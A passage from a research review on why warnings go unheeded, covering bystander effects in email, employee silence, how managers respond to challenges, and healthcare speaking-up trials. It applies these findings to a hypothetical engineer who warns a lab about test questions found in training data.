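One experiment inside a company found no bystander effect. LaMastro and McFarland (2011), in *Factors Affecting Email Response Rates in a Corporate Environment*, emailed 96 employees of a manufacturer, singly or in groups of four or eight, asking them to complete a survey about computer services. Overall, 77% did so, including 26 of the 32 people addressed alone, 22 of the 32 in groups of four and 26 of the 32 in groups of eight. A deadline and an attachment from the chief executive made no clear difference either. With only 32 people per group size, the experiment could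 have missed a moderate effect. Each person also had to complete the survey individually, and the request came from someone in the IT department whose help they might soon need. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that colleagues ignore each other as readily as strangers do.

### Asking people by name

Markey's chat-room results suggested that addressing someone by name could undo the effect of group size. Fatkin and Lansdown (2017), in *[Insert name here]*, tested this by random assignment. They had 176 students each send one Facebook message to one, three, six or nine friends, asking them to fill in a ten-minute survey. Half the messages greeted every friend by first name, and the rest began "Hi" or "Hi all". The messages went to 471 friends in total, and 23% of those greeted by name responded, compared with 12% of the others.

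| Friends on the message | Greeted by name | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 6 | 20% | 6% |
| 9 | 23% | 8% |

Including a person's name had almost no effect on how often they responded when addressed alone, and most of the gain came in the larger groups. This roughly fits the named-owner model, since people named in a message to a group of nine responded about as often as people addressed alone. But the overall test of whether names matter more in larger groups was not significant, and the 471 responses are not fully independent because friends in the same group shared a sender.

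The messages also named every recipient, so no one person became responsible. A greeting may therefore work because it shows that the sender had particular people in mind. Naming one person and saying what she should do ought to work better still. Markey's result suggests this, but it concerns how quickly help arrived, and he had no lone bystanders for comparison.

### Problems that everyone already knows about

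The bystander effect can also keep people from raising an alarm at all. *Bystander helping in response to a staged incident of cyberaggression*, a master's thesis, put 111 people in a chat where one participant appeared to bully another. Nobody asked them for help. The odds that a participant would defend the victim or contact the researcher were about 60% lower when bystanders were present. Some participants suspected that the bullying was staged, which weakens the result.

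Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) looked for the same thing at work in *The voice bystander effect*. They argue that the more certain employees are that their peers know something, the less personally responsible each one feels for telling a manager. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company and found that employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought others knew of. A survey cannot show that the shared knowledge caused the silence, so the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates in a mock hierarchy and a scenario experiment with 440 working adults (sample sizes for all three studies are from Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). Both experiments supported the same explanation.

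The effect is strongest when an employee's peers get on well with their managers. An employee who thinks her colleagues could easily mention the problem has more reason to leave it to them. An approachable manager may therefore hear less than she expects about problems her whole team can see.

In all three studies, the result held when the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. So this silence is distinct from silence caused by fear or futility, and making staff feel safer will not necessarily end it. If six engineers have noticed test questions in the training log, each may assume that the evaluations team heard about it weeks ago. Marta's post does not fully solve this either, because the other five may have evidence that would strengthen her claim and may assume that somebody has already supplied it.

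### Alarms that are often false

Someone who has dealt with many false alarms may stop responding, even when nobody else could respond. Most experiments on this use machine alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), participants worked on a demanding task while true and false alarms sounded. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. The rest responded to nearly all or nearly none.

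Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching. It is a poor policy, though it sounds reasonable. A receiver who can't tell one alarm from the next should check every alarm if the share of true ones is above her threshold, and none if it is below. In the invented lab, 16 of the 114 alarms are true. A manager who matched would check about 16 alarms, chosen roughly at random, and find two of the real problems. If she checked all 114, she would find about 14.

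Results from real workplaces can be better than this. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined almost 500 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but the study found no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. The controllers could look at the aircraft on their own screens, and had often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. Someone who can check a claim in seconds doesn't have to guess which warnings deserve attention, but few people in the launch chat can check the filter at all.

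It is less clear how far the results on machines apply to people. A machine's alarms may all sound alike, but messages from staff differ in their evidence and in who sent them. A manager who checks only 14% of alarms could do much better than chance if she picks those with the best evidence, or worse if she picks those from senders she likes. Experiments with a single alarm system also cannot show whether, after Marta has been wrong once, the manager would trust only Marta less or everyone who writes about training data.

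### From a library's web address to a launch warning

The email experiments leave out doubt about whether help is needed, which the models suggest matters more than group size. Nobody had to decide whether the student needed the library's address. Blair and colleagues say that pluralistic ignorance could not explain their result, because the request was explicit and unambiguous. A reader of Marta's post has to work out whether there is a problem. Other people's silence is therefore probably more damaging in the launch chat than in the email experiments, as Stalder's results for groups whose members could see each other would suggest.

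Looking up a web address also takes a minute and upsets nobody, whereas checking the filter may take half a day, and the result may delay a launch. None of the email experiments tested a request that demanding, so they cannot show whether naming someone in the greeting would still help when that person is overloaded or has a reason to hope the claim is false.

Colleagues are probably more likely than strangers to help Marta, because they will meet her again and often know who has the relevant expertise. Blair and colleagues cite experiments by Bickman from the early 1970s in which bystanders did not discourage a person from helping if those bystanders could not help. An engineer who knows that she alone in the chat understands the filter may feel as responsible as if she had received a private message. But in a chat with 400 members, she may well assume that somebody else understands it better.

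The experimenters mostly counted replies, including ones that would not resolve an alarm. One of Barron and Yechiam's recipients, for example, told the student to "Look on the web page!" A more useful measure for a lab is how often someone with authority checks the claim and reports back, which none of these experiments recorded. A lab could test this itself, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. It could plant harmless faults in some training logs, have a few engineers report them along with some mistaken claims, and vary whether each report goes to a channel or to a named person.

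## Surveys and field studies of employees and managers

The senders in the email experiments mostly wrote to strangers, but Marta will still need the launch manager's cooperation next month, and both remember what happened the last time she raised a concern. Organisational psychologists have studied working relationships like this, mainly by asking employees why they keep quiet and measuring how managers react to those who speak up.

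### Fear and futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% of them could recall an important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Ng, Lucianetti and colleagues note in *You Speak, I Speak* that the most common reason, mentioned by about 30%, was that people at work would view or label them negatively. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared retaliation.

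The most common fear is therefore fairly mild. Marta may not expect anyone to fire her over a post about a log file, but she could easily become known as the person who panics before every launch. A policy against retaliation does little to prevent that, because colleagues can form this opinion of her without breaking the policy.

Employees also follow unwritten rules they may never have tested on their current manager. Detert and Edmondson (2011) describe five in *Implicit Voice Theories*: don't criticise something the boss may feel attached to, don't speak without solid data or a solution, don't go over the boss's head, don't embarrass the boss in public, and expect speaking up to hurt your career. People who believed these more strongly kept quiet more often. Marta's post broke at least two rules, since she had no solution to offer and wrote in front of 400 people. Another engineer with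 the same log file might well have said nothing, even to a manager who would have welcomed the warning.

*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2023), a review of a decade of research, counts safety and the prospect of making a difference among the main influences on whether employees speak up. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier results with new surveys and found that psychological safety was the better predictor of silence, while a sense of having an impact was the better predictor of how often people spoke up.

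These results are compatible because silence, in this research, means withholding a concern. An engineer who never opens the training logs neither speaks up nor withholds anything, while one who reports three problems a month may be keeping a fourth to herself. Fear predicts this kind of silence better than futility does. But nobody asked Marta to look at the logs, and staff who think looking is pointless will probably have fewer concerns to withhold. Most of these results also come from questionnaires in which the same person reports how safe she feels and how much she withholds, and a bad month at work could change both answers.

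Futility can also lead people to confront their organisation. In *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, Huang, Wilkinson and Barry (2023) argue that when employees have little reason to think anyone will hear them and act, their response depends on their motive. Those who only want to help the organisation may give up, while those who feel that something is unfair are more likely to turn to confrontation, including whistleblowing. They have yet to test this theory, but it would explain how the same lack of response could leave one engineer silent and lead another to contact a journalist.

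People stay quiet out of fear or because they think speaking up is futile, but also because they assume a colleague has already told the manager. This last reason is known as the voice bystander effect.

### After a concern goes nowhere

Researchers have rarely measured what happens to people whose concerns get no response. In *When Voice Matters*, Bashshur and Oc (2015) reviewed a literature of more than 1,000 studies on the effects of voice. They point out that most definitions of voice include a wish to change something, yet researchers seldom check whether anything changed. Studies of fairness at work, for example, usually record only whether employees had an opportunity to speak. Bashshur and Oc found at most three studies in that field that looked at people whose views were ignored.

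Hunton, Price and Hall (1996) found that people's output was 41% lower when others ignored their views than when others acted on them. This comparison doesn't show how people would have worked if others had rejected their views but explained why.

Older experiments address that question more directly. In 1979 Folger and colleagues varied whether participants could express a view and whether they then received a fair share of the rewards. When the shares were fair, participants who had expressed a view thought the procedure fairer than those who had not. When the shares were unfair and nobody had acted on their view, they thought it less fair than participants who had no chance to speak, which Folger called the frustration effect. In 1990, however, Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that people rated a process as fairer when they could give their opinion after the decision, too late to influence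 it, than when they could not give it at all.

People apparently value being heard even when it changes nothing, but resent a hearing that ends in an outcome they consider unfair. This suggests that a lab's form for raising concerns can do more harm than having no form if the concerns then go unanswered, and that a refusal need not make the sender resentful. But participants in these experiments were judging how someone had treated them, while Marta is worried that a test result may be worthless, so a polite hearing may satisfy her less.

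The way a manager turns down a suggestion also seems to affect whether the employee speaks up again. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, an article from the American professional society for work psychologists, cites a 2019 study by King, Ryan and Van Dyne of employees whose managers had declined their suggestions. The researchers found that a considerate explanation made employees more willing to speak up in future, partly because it left them feeling safe. Explaining a refusal may therefore make employees less afraid to speak up, as well as less likely to think it futile.

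Some people stop raising concerns because they leave. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, compared restaurants and found that more speaking up went with more departures only where managers seemed unwilling or unable to change anything. The link's variation with managers' capacity to act can't be explained solely by the possibility that badly run restaurants might have more complaints and more resignations. If the same happens in labs, those that don't respond lose the people who noticed problems, and then receive fewer warnings without becoming safer.

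### How managers take a challenge

Managers who receive warnings have their own reasons for not answering them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared speaking up to change accepted practice ("challenging" voice) with speaking up to defend it ("supportive" voice). According to a summary in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, the first of its three studies used reports from store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who challenged existing practice tended to get lower performance ratings than people who defended it.

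This result alone could mean that superiors hear challenges in the remarks of people they already think badly of. The second study rules this out by giving 45 business students and working professionals written material from an imaginary employee. Those who read the challenging version thought the employee was less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to adopt the employee's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookshop chain. Members who challenged more again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

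Burris shows only that managers prefer agreement to criticism. Bashshur and Oc exclude supportive voice from their definition of voice because someone defending current policy is not trying to change anything. A fairer test for Marta would compare her warning with a suggestion for improving the launch, since both ask the manager to do something differently.

Other studies link speaking up with good ratings. Bashshur and Oc report an average correlation of 0.59 between speaking up and performance as rated by supervisors, peers or the employees themselves, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with objective measures such as productivity was only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. People who speak up may look better than they are, or raters may credit people they like with speaking up. Either way, ratings are a poor guide to whether someone's concerns were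 sound.

Employees who raise problems seem to fare worse than those who bring ideas. Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001) expected outspoken employees to get more promotions and pay rises, but found that they got fewer. After seeing this result, they suggested that people who point out problems without solving them damage their working relationships. Whiting and colleagues (2012) found that speaking up improved ratings more when the speaker offered a solution, spoke early, seemed trustworthy and knew the subject. Marta offered no solution, spoke eight days before the launch and does not work on biosecurity.

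### Managers without confidence and managers without control

Some managers avoid hearing concerns. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) argues that they do so because criticism threatens the ego of someone who already feels inadequate. In a survey of managers and their staff, managers who doubted their own competence asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. An experiment that manipulated people's confidence as managers supported this explanation.

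Sherf and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* that managers with little power to change anything may prefer not to ask for concerns, because asking creates an expectation that they will act. Even managers who have that power may not ask, because changes disrupt work immediately and bring benefits later. The theory therefore predicts that managers will ask most when they have control over their work and also take a long view. Maryland Smith (2019), the business school's news service, reports that the results held in experiments with 160 students and 424 working adults, and in two surveys of employees paired with their managers.

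The two explanations call for different remedies. If the launch manager is insecure, a lab could train her to listen better, or phrase warnings so that they don't reflect badly on her. If she has no authority to delay the launch and her bonus depends on the date, that training will achieve little. She needs the authority, or a quick way to reach somebody who has it.

UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* favors the second explanation because, if ego were the problem, confident managers should ask for more input, and often they do not. The objection is reasonable, but confident managers may fail to ask for a different reason, such as thinking they already know the answer. Insecurity could still explain why the others don't ask. The experiments show that both pressures can operate, but not how common each is among managers in general, let alone in AI labs.

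In the week before a launch, lack of control seems the more likely problem. The manager has little room to change the plan and good reason to think about the next eight days rather than the next year, and more confidence would change little about her situation. However, both sets of studies mainly measured whether managers *ask* for input. An alarm is unsolicited by definition, and a manager who would never have invited Marta's post may still deal with it properly once it arrives.

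MacMillan and colleagues (2020) studied prohibitive voice, the kind that points out harm. Employees who were close to their managers did not raise more concerns, and managers were not more receptive to concerns from them, according to Hurst, a member of the team, in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*. The team had expected both effects. An employee who gets on well with her manager may have more to lose by bringing bad news. This weakens the case for Marta to start with her own manager, who, the email records suggest, would at least be more likely to reply.

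### Nobody checked who was right

Almost none of this research records whether the concerns that managers rejected were correct. Suppose two managers each receive 20 concerns, of which three are well-founded. The first investigates, accepts those three and rejects the other 17. The second accepts three unfounded concerns from people she likes. In a survey that measures how often managers endorse concerns, both would have a rate of 15%, and if their staff were equally annoyed, the results would show no difference between them.

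Asking employees who raised concerns doesn't reliably show whether those concerns were valid. Most believe they had a point, and those whose concerns went nowhere may remember them as more prescient than they were. Managers have an incentive to remember the same concerns as less prescient. Interviews about employee silence record only employees' own judgment of what was important enough to raise, so some of the unspoken concerns would have been mistaken. Researchers can't exclude the mistaken ones afterwards because nobody investigated them.

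Experiments could better test whether managers reject correct warnings, because the experimenter can decide in advance which claims are true. Burris's experiments show that people are penalized for challenging an established practice, but they measure acceptance and ratings, not whether rejecting the challenge was a mistake. A stronger test for labs would give managers equally accurate warnings, some awkward and some convenient, and let them pay to check each one. Checking the awkward ones less often would be a clear error. The evidence that managers resist challenges is much stronger than the evidence that they resist *correct* challenges.

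### Better messages and more messages

A manager has to recognize a concern before judging it. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) compared how much employees thought they spoke up with how much their managers thought they did. Employees whose own estimate was higher than their manager's got worse ratings and were more likely to lose their jobs. For example, an employee might say she has warned the launch manager twice, while the manager remembers a question about duplicate files and a remark at lunch.

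The University of Windsor's *Helping workers find their voice benefits employees and employers, say researchers* describes five studies, with nearly 1,500 participants in total, in which Brykman and Raver examined what makes recipients consider a message good. They judged messages by four features: sound reasoning, feasibility, shared goals and novelty. Colleagues and managers thought more highly of people whose messages had these features, regardless of how often they spoke. People with good messages earned better evaluations the more they spoke up, while those with poor messages earned worse ones.

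This advice is useful for most suggestions, but it works against repeated warnings. If nobody answers Marta's post, she should probably post again, but the second message isn't new and may strike the manager as nagging. A manager who judges it by these four features would mark her down because the lab failed to answer her first message. Marta can avoid some of this by adding something new each time, such as the exact log lines or the name of the person who can open the filter's settings.

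Asking for better messages also discourages some warnings, because many employees already think they need solid data or a solution before they speak. In the worked example earlier, an imperfect check was worth making once the probability of a real problem passed about 3%. An engineer who waits until she is 80% sure would hold back many concerns that deserve an hour of someone's time, and the launch may happen before she is sure. A lab does better to ask for a short statement of what the sender saw and how confident she is, and to leave the solution to the owner.

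Brykman and Raver, too, measured what people thought of the sender. A well-argued warning may help Marta get promoted even if nobody opens the filter's settings.

### In front of others or in private

*Keeping It Between Us* (Isaakyan, Sherf and colleagues, 2021) found that managers were less likely to endorse a suggestion when an employee made it in front of other people. A public suggestion threatens the manager's image, which makes the manager defensive. The effect was weaker when the manager and employee had a good relationship. Employees seem to know this, since one of the rules Detert and Edmondson identified is not to embarrass the boss in public.

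A private message is easy to ignore, and colleagues who saw the same files cannot add what they know. Posting the warning in a group chat lets colleagues see it and may encourage them to speak up too. In two experiments, with 661 and 548 people, and a field study of 549, Ng and colleagues found that people who had seen a coworker make a suggestion were more inclined to make their own. They felt more capable of doing so and thought it more likely to be useful.

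*Every voice has its bright and dark sides* (Lin, Fatimah and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in an experiment and a study that followed people's working days. Observers felt inspired when a coworker spoke up, and spoke up more themselves. But those who believed that one person's gain must be another's loss were more likely to find it distressing, and distressed observers behaved worse towards others at work. A public post can therefore win allies, but it can also annoy a colleague who thinks Marta is showing off. The reply that observers see presumably matters too.

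The case for raising concerns privately is that managers are more likely to endorse them, but endorsing a concern is different from answering it. A manager who feels exposed by a public message may be less willing to agree with Marta but more obliged to reply. Neither Isaakyan and colleagues' study nor the email experiments were designed to measure this obligation, and nobody in the email experiments had a reputation to protect. The two bodies of research therefore conflict less directly than they seem to, since a private message can probably get a friendlier hearing even if a public one is harder to ignore.

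Marta can both write to her manager privately and post publicly, and the order may matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a private message has a 50% chance of leading to a proper check and a public post has a 40% chance. If she writes privately first and posts only if she hears nothing, her overall chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. Posting first gives the same 70% if the manager takes no offence. But if the post makes the manager defensive, so that the later private message has only a 30% chance, the total falls to 58%. If she has time for both, writing privately first is better whenever a public post would make the private message less likely to work.

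Marta could also write to the owner and copy one colleague who understands the filter. This gives her a witness while keeping the audience small, and the colleague can confirm or correct the claim before it reaches the launch chat. An anonymous report is harder to assess. Bashshur and Oc cite research in which feedback from staff changed managers' performance more when it was anonymous, but that feedback was about the managers' own conduct. A warning about test data usually needs a conversation, and an owner who can't ask Marta which log she read may struggle to check it.

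### Colleagues who cannot act, and colleagues who help

Whether Marta writes to one person or many, she needs to reach someone who can act. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, asked 117 managers and professionals to describe times when they had spoken up to their own boss, to another manager and to a coworker. The researchers then coded the answers:

| What the accounts mentioned | Own boss | Another manager | Coworker |
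|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient could make the decision or provide resources | 50% | 37% | 21% |
| Recipient could influence others | 25% | 23% | 2% |
| Speaker had discussed it with someone else first | 46% | 70% | 11% |

The last row covers only the cases where the order of the conversations was clear. Most people who prepared before approaching their boss had gone to a coworker first, often to test the idea or work out how to present it. They also told coworkers things without expecting any result. In a later study by the same team, a bank teller said of one such conversation that she needed someone to "sound off on".

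That second study covered 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches of nine North American credit unions, which are banks owned by their members. Employees named the people they brought ideas to, and a year later senior executives rated each branch. After adjusting for factors such as branch size and the manager's past performance, each additional employee who brought ideas to the branch manager was associated with a rating about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied) higher. Each additional person from another branch who did so was associated with a rating about 0.12 standard deviations higher. How often each person spoke up made no clear difference, so branches seem to benefit more when managers hear from more people than when they hear more often from the same ones.

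Branches where more employees took ideas to their coworkers had lower ratings. When the share of coworker pairs in which one brought ideas to the other was ten percentage points higher, the branch's rating was about 0.16 standard deviations lower. Ratings were also lower where employees took their ideas mainly to one or two popular coworkers who had no more authority than anyone else. Detert and colleagues think these conversations take up time and spread frustration without reaching anyone who can fix the problem.

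The causation may run the other way. Employees whose manager never responds may turn to each other, and the manager would then be the cause of both the talk and the poor rating. Before the statistical adjustments, the relationship between coworker talk and ratings was also weak enough to be due to chance. The question was about ideas for attracting business and improving customer satisfaction, which are very different from warnings. A coworker in a lab may also have more power than a bank teller. An engineer on the data team can open the filter's settings without asking anyone, and Detert and colleagues say that the pattern could differ in research-intensive work.

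Coworkers can also get a concern addressed after a manager has turned it down. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, 2021) followed ideas that lower-ranking members of a healthcare team raised in meetings. Colleagues sometimes continued to support a rejected idea until the team adopted it. They repeated it in later meetings and credited the person who had raised it. They also asked questions that clarified it, vouched for it, tried it on a small scale to show that it worked, or named its weaknesses so that the team could fix them.

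In these cases, coworkers took the idea back to people who could act on it instead of only commiserating. If the launch manager dismisses Marta's post, a colleague could open the log, confirm that the test questions are there and ask the head of evaluations whether the filter removed them. That adds independent evidence, which a thumbs-up does not, and makes the alarm harder to dismiss as one person's anxiety.

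Repetition can also make a false claim seem stronger, and the healthcare study traced how ideas came to be adopted, not whether they deserved to be. The most useful habit when raising an alarm is therefore to state its weaknesses openly. Someone who writes "this only matters if the filter failed, and I haven't been able to check that" keeps Marta's question open without claiming more than the log shows, and tells the owner what to look at first. Marta's colleagues have only eight days, however, whereas the healthcare team could return to an idea at one meeting after another.

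## Healthcare trials of speaking up and listening

Surveys of managers rarely show whether the warnings they rejected were correct. Hospital researchers can avoid this problem by staging a medical case in which an actor makes a planned mistake, so that anyone who objects is right. They can then change what they teach junior staff, or how the senior person behaves, and count how many people object.

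### Why hospitals studied this early

Hospitals could trace deaths to ignored warnings. *Axing the totem pole*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that advises doctors on legal risk, describes a medical student who told two surgeons they were operating on the wrong side. They ignored her and removed the patient's healthy kidney, and the patient died a month later. The article also mentions a simulation in which more than half of the trainee anaesthetists gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness because a consultant told them to, although they knew the patient did not want it.

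The student warned the surgeons, who did not listen. The trainees had a different problem, because they followed an order they knew was wrong. Hospitals have mostly tried to fix the trainees' problem by teaching junior staff to object.

*Adaptation and validation of a Korean version* (Ahn and Kim, 2024) reports that one in ten patients still suffers harm during hospital care. It credits the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* with making safety a central concern. Staff knew that objections could work. In one study that Okuyama and colleagues reviewed, about three-quarters of doctors remembered a case in which a trainee had spoken up to prevent harm.

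Airlines already trained crew members to question a captain's plans, which gave healthcare a model. Surgical trainees had less guidance than airline crews. The 18 interviewed for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) felt torn between their duty to the patient and the supervisor's right to make the final decision.

### What hospitals teach people to say

Under the two-challenge rule, which came from aviation, staff raise a concern and, if nobody deals with it, raise it again. If that fails too, they go to someone else or stop the procedure. A nurse who thinks a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg might say, "The consent form says left, and this is the right leg." If the surgeon carries on, she says, "I still think this is the wrong leg. Please check the form before you cut." If the surgeon still doesn't stop, she calls another surgeon. The rule allows for the surgeon not having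 heard her the first time. It also establishes in advance when she may go over the surgeon's head, which many employees believe they should never do.

Graded assertiveness starts mildly and gets firmer. The best-known version is CUS, for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety". A nurse might begin, "I'm concerned that we haven't checked her allergies." If the doctor reaches for the drug anyway, the nurse says, "I'm uncomfortable giving this before we check," and then, "This is a safety issue. Please stop."

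PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency) begins with a question instead. *Speaking up for Safety*, a five-minute training card from Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, describes an anaesthetist who thinks the surgeon has touched a non-sterile part of the operating light. The anaesthetist could probe by asking "Did your glove touch the light?" and, at the emergency step, could say "Stop and change your gloves."

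Structured handover puts the parts of a message in a fixed order, such as ISBAR (identify, situation, background, assessment, recommendation). A nurse using it might say, "This is Ana, the nurse on ward four. Mr Hale's blood pressure has dropped sharply. He had bowel surgery this morning. I think he's bleeding. Please come and see him now." Some courses add a "check-back", in which the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can correct it. If the launch manager had done this with Marta's post, she would have found out at once that he took it for a question about duplicate files.

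Handover training can improve how teams work without changing how they feel about safety. *Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions to clarify roles* includes a 2008 American study of a four-hour handover course for operating theatre teams. Communication and briefings before operations improved compared with a hospital site that didn't have the course, but questionnaires on safety culture showed no difference.

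### Training the person who speaks

The best-known trial of speaking-up training found no effect. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) studied 71 fully qualified anaesthetists from five Boston institutions who were attending a compulsory course on handling crises. They were randomly assigned to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before a simulated operation (35 people) or after it (36 people). During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each created a problem that called for an objection. Video recordings showed no significant difference in speaking up between the groups in any of the three situations.

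The result rules out a very large improvement, but a trial this small could easily miss a smaller, useful one. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. If the workshop had raised that share to 40%, a trial with about 35 people per group would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the change.

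The participants' explanations suggest why a workshop might not be enough. They most often mentioned uncertainty about the issue as an obstacle, along with others such as respect for the colleague's experience and the repercussions they expected. They said it helped to have wording to use, which the workshop supplied, but also to be certain about the consequences of speaking up or to get a second opinion. A script does little for someone who isn't sure that anything is wrong, though it can help someone who knows what is wrong but not how to say it.

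A smaller study in Zurich had a more encouraging result. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *U Can't Touch This*, had 20 two-person teams put a simulated patient under anaesthetic twice, while a doctor working with the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Nobody objected the first time. Between the two rounds, 12 teams received information about hygiene. The other eight received the same information, thought about what stopped them from speaking up and learned a simple way to do it. In the second round, these eight teams showed 13% more speaking-up behaviour than the others.

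It is unclear from the published summary whether the researchers assigned teams at random, and with eight teams in one group, a few talkative people could account for much of the difference. The confidence ratings may be more useful. Participants rated their confidence that they would speak up at an average of 5.5 out of 7 at the start, when none of them did, so a survey of confidence at this hospital would not have revealed their silence. The training did not change that rating.

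### Changing how the senior person behaves

*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) varied the surgeon's behavior rather than the juniors' training. The researchers taught 55 medical students to use a surgical simulator, including the rule to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. With 28 randomly chosen students, the surgeon used encouraging lines such as "Your opinion is important." With the other 27, he said things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." In both groups, he later told the student to cut without burning first.

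Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. Of those who had heard a few encouraging sentences from the surgeon, 23 (82%) spoke up, compared with eight (30%) of those who had heard discouraging ones.

This is much more than either training study achieved, but the studies are hard to compare. Medical students probably depend more on a surgeon's cues than qualified anaesthetists do on a colleague's. The experiment also had no group whose surgeon neither encouraged nor discouraged speaking up. If, for example, 75% of students would normally have objected, then telling students to keep quiet caused most of the gap, and a manager who is already civil would gain little by adding encouragement.

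Real seniors also have to be willing to change. In *Improving operating room safety*, a hospital trained 60 surgeons in how teams make and catch mistakes, and encouraged them to hold a short briefing before each operation. Two surgeons already did this routinely, and the training persuaded about 20 more. Most of the others saw the value of briefings but thought they would slow the operation down. If a third of seniors changed after training, and each of them produced the full 52-point effect, speaking up would rise by about 17 points on average, fairly close to what the Zurich study found by training juniors.

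The advantage of focusing on senior staff is that each one affects everyone who works with them. Michaela Kolbe, a psychologist who has studied anaesthesia teams, makes a similar case in Medical Xpress' *Speaking up improves anaesthesiological treatment, study finds* (2012). She says training alone is not enough, and that people speak up more often when the doctor in charge asks them before the procedure to mention anything abnormal.

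Being pleasant to staff does not replace asking them to raise concerns. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* (Barlow, Morse and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vauk, Seelandt and colleagues found staff had more difficulty speaking up to someone civil than to someone rude. People may not want to damage a good relationship, or rudeness may make them angry enough to object. The survey findings on close working relationships fit the first explanation.

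Rudeness does other harm, however. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing* reports a randomised trial in which an actor was either briefly rude or neutral to small teams of nurses before they tried to revive a simulated patient. Two-thirds of the teams that met the rude actor made a major error, giving two shocks in breach of the protocol, while none of the other teams did. Overall performance scores did not differ, so the difference in errors may partly reflect which error was chosen for comparison.

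### How often training changed behaviour

Reviews of the field find more evidence that training changes people's self-reports than that it changes what they do. Okuyama and colleagues found five studies that measured whether training helped people speak up. Trainee doctors spoke up more after training in two of them, and in the other three more people said they felt able to speak up.

O'Donovan and McAuliffe searched nearly 9,000 records and found 14 interventions in healthcare meant to improve psychological safety or speaking up. The results were mixed. In four of the studies, researchers watched what staff did in simulated cases:

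| Study | What the researchers tried | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pian-Smith and colleagues | Workshop and simulation for anaesthetists | Improved |
| Thomas and colleagues | Teamwork course, then a simulated resuscitation | More questions, information sharing and assertion than in the control group |
| Raemer and colleagues | 50-minute workshop for anaesthetists | No significant change |
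| O'Connor and colleagues | Videos of senior doctors describing their own early difficulties | No significant change |

Four trials are too few to estimate how often such training works, but their split results show that a well-meant course can easily fail. Pian-Smith's participants also knew that they would get chances to practise speaking up, which makes their improvement less surprising. The interns who watched O'Connor's videos developed better attitudes to speaking up to seniors but behaved much as before.

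Most of the other studies relied on questionnaires. After one course, 78% of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority, and Sayre and colleagues found higher speaking-up scores among nurses who had watched a video of senior staff promising their support. These improvements may be real, but the Zurich participants were already confident and still said nothing, so a high rating is weak evidence of what someone will do when a senior colleague makes a mistake.

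*Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* has a similar limitation, because it compared staff ratings of how easy it was to speak up, not whether staff caught more errors. It covered operations before and after surgical teams introduced structured briefings during surgery. Anaesthesia staff, scrub technicians and circulating staff found speaking up easier afterwards, while trainee surgeons, who had rated it easy from the start, did not change. Average ratings were already between 5.8 and 6.3 out of 7.

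Later work has not strengthened the case for classroom training. In *The application of communication accommodation theory to understand receiver reactions*, Barlow, Watson and colleagues (2023) cite a 2021 review by Jones and colleagues for the view that existing hierarchies make such training less effective. *Creating psychological safety and multidisciplinary team engagement* reaches much the same conclusion and argues that senior staff are responsible for making it safe for team members to speak up.

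### How people react when someone challenges them

An objection achieves little if the person who hears it carries on regardless. Long and colleagues (2020) interviewed 79 senior operating theatre staff in New Zealand about being challenged, and found that people interpret a challenge through "filters", such as whether they think they can make mistakes, how much they respect the speaker and whether they understand how hard it is to speak up. One surgeon might therefore be insulted by a comment that another would find helpful.

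Barlow and colleagues tested the effect of wording. In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds* (2023), 208 clinicians read two short scenarios in which a colleague corrected them for breaking a hygiene rule. In one, the colleague explained the concern and asked for their view. In the other, the colleague gave a curt order. The clinicians rated how acceptable this was, from 1 to 7:

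| Who received the correction | Explanation and question | Curt order |
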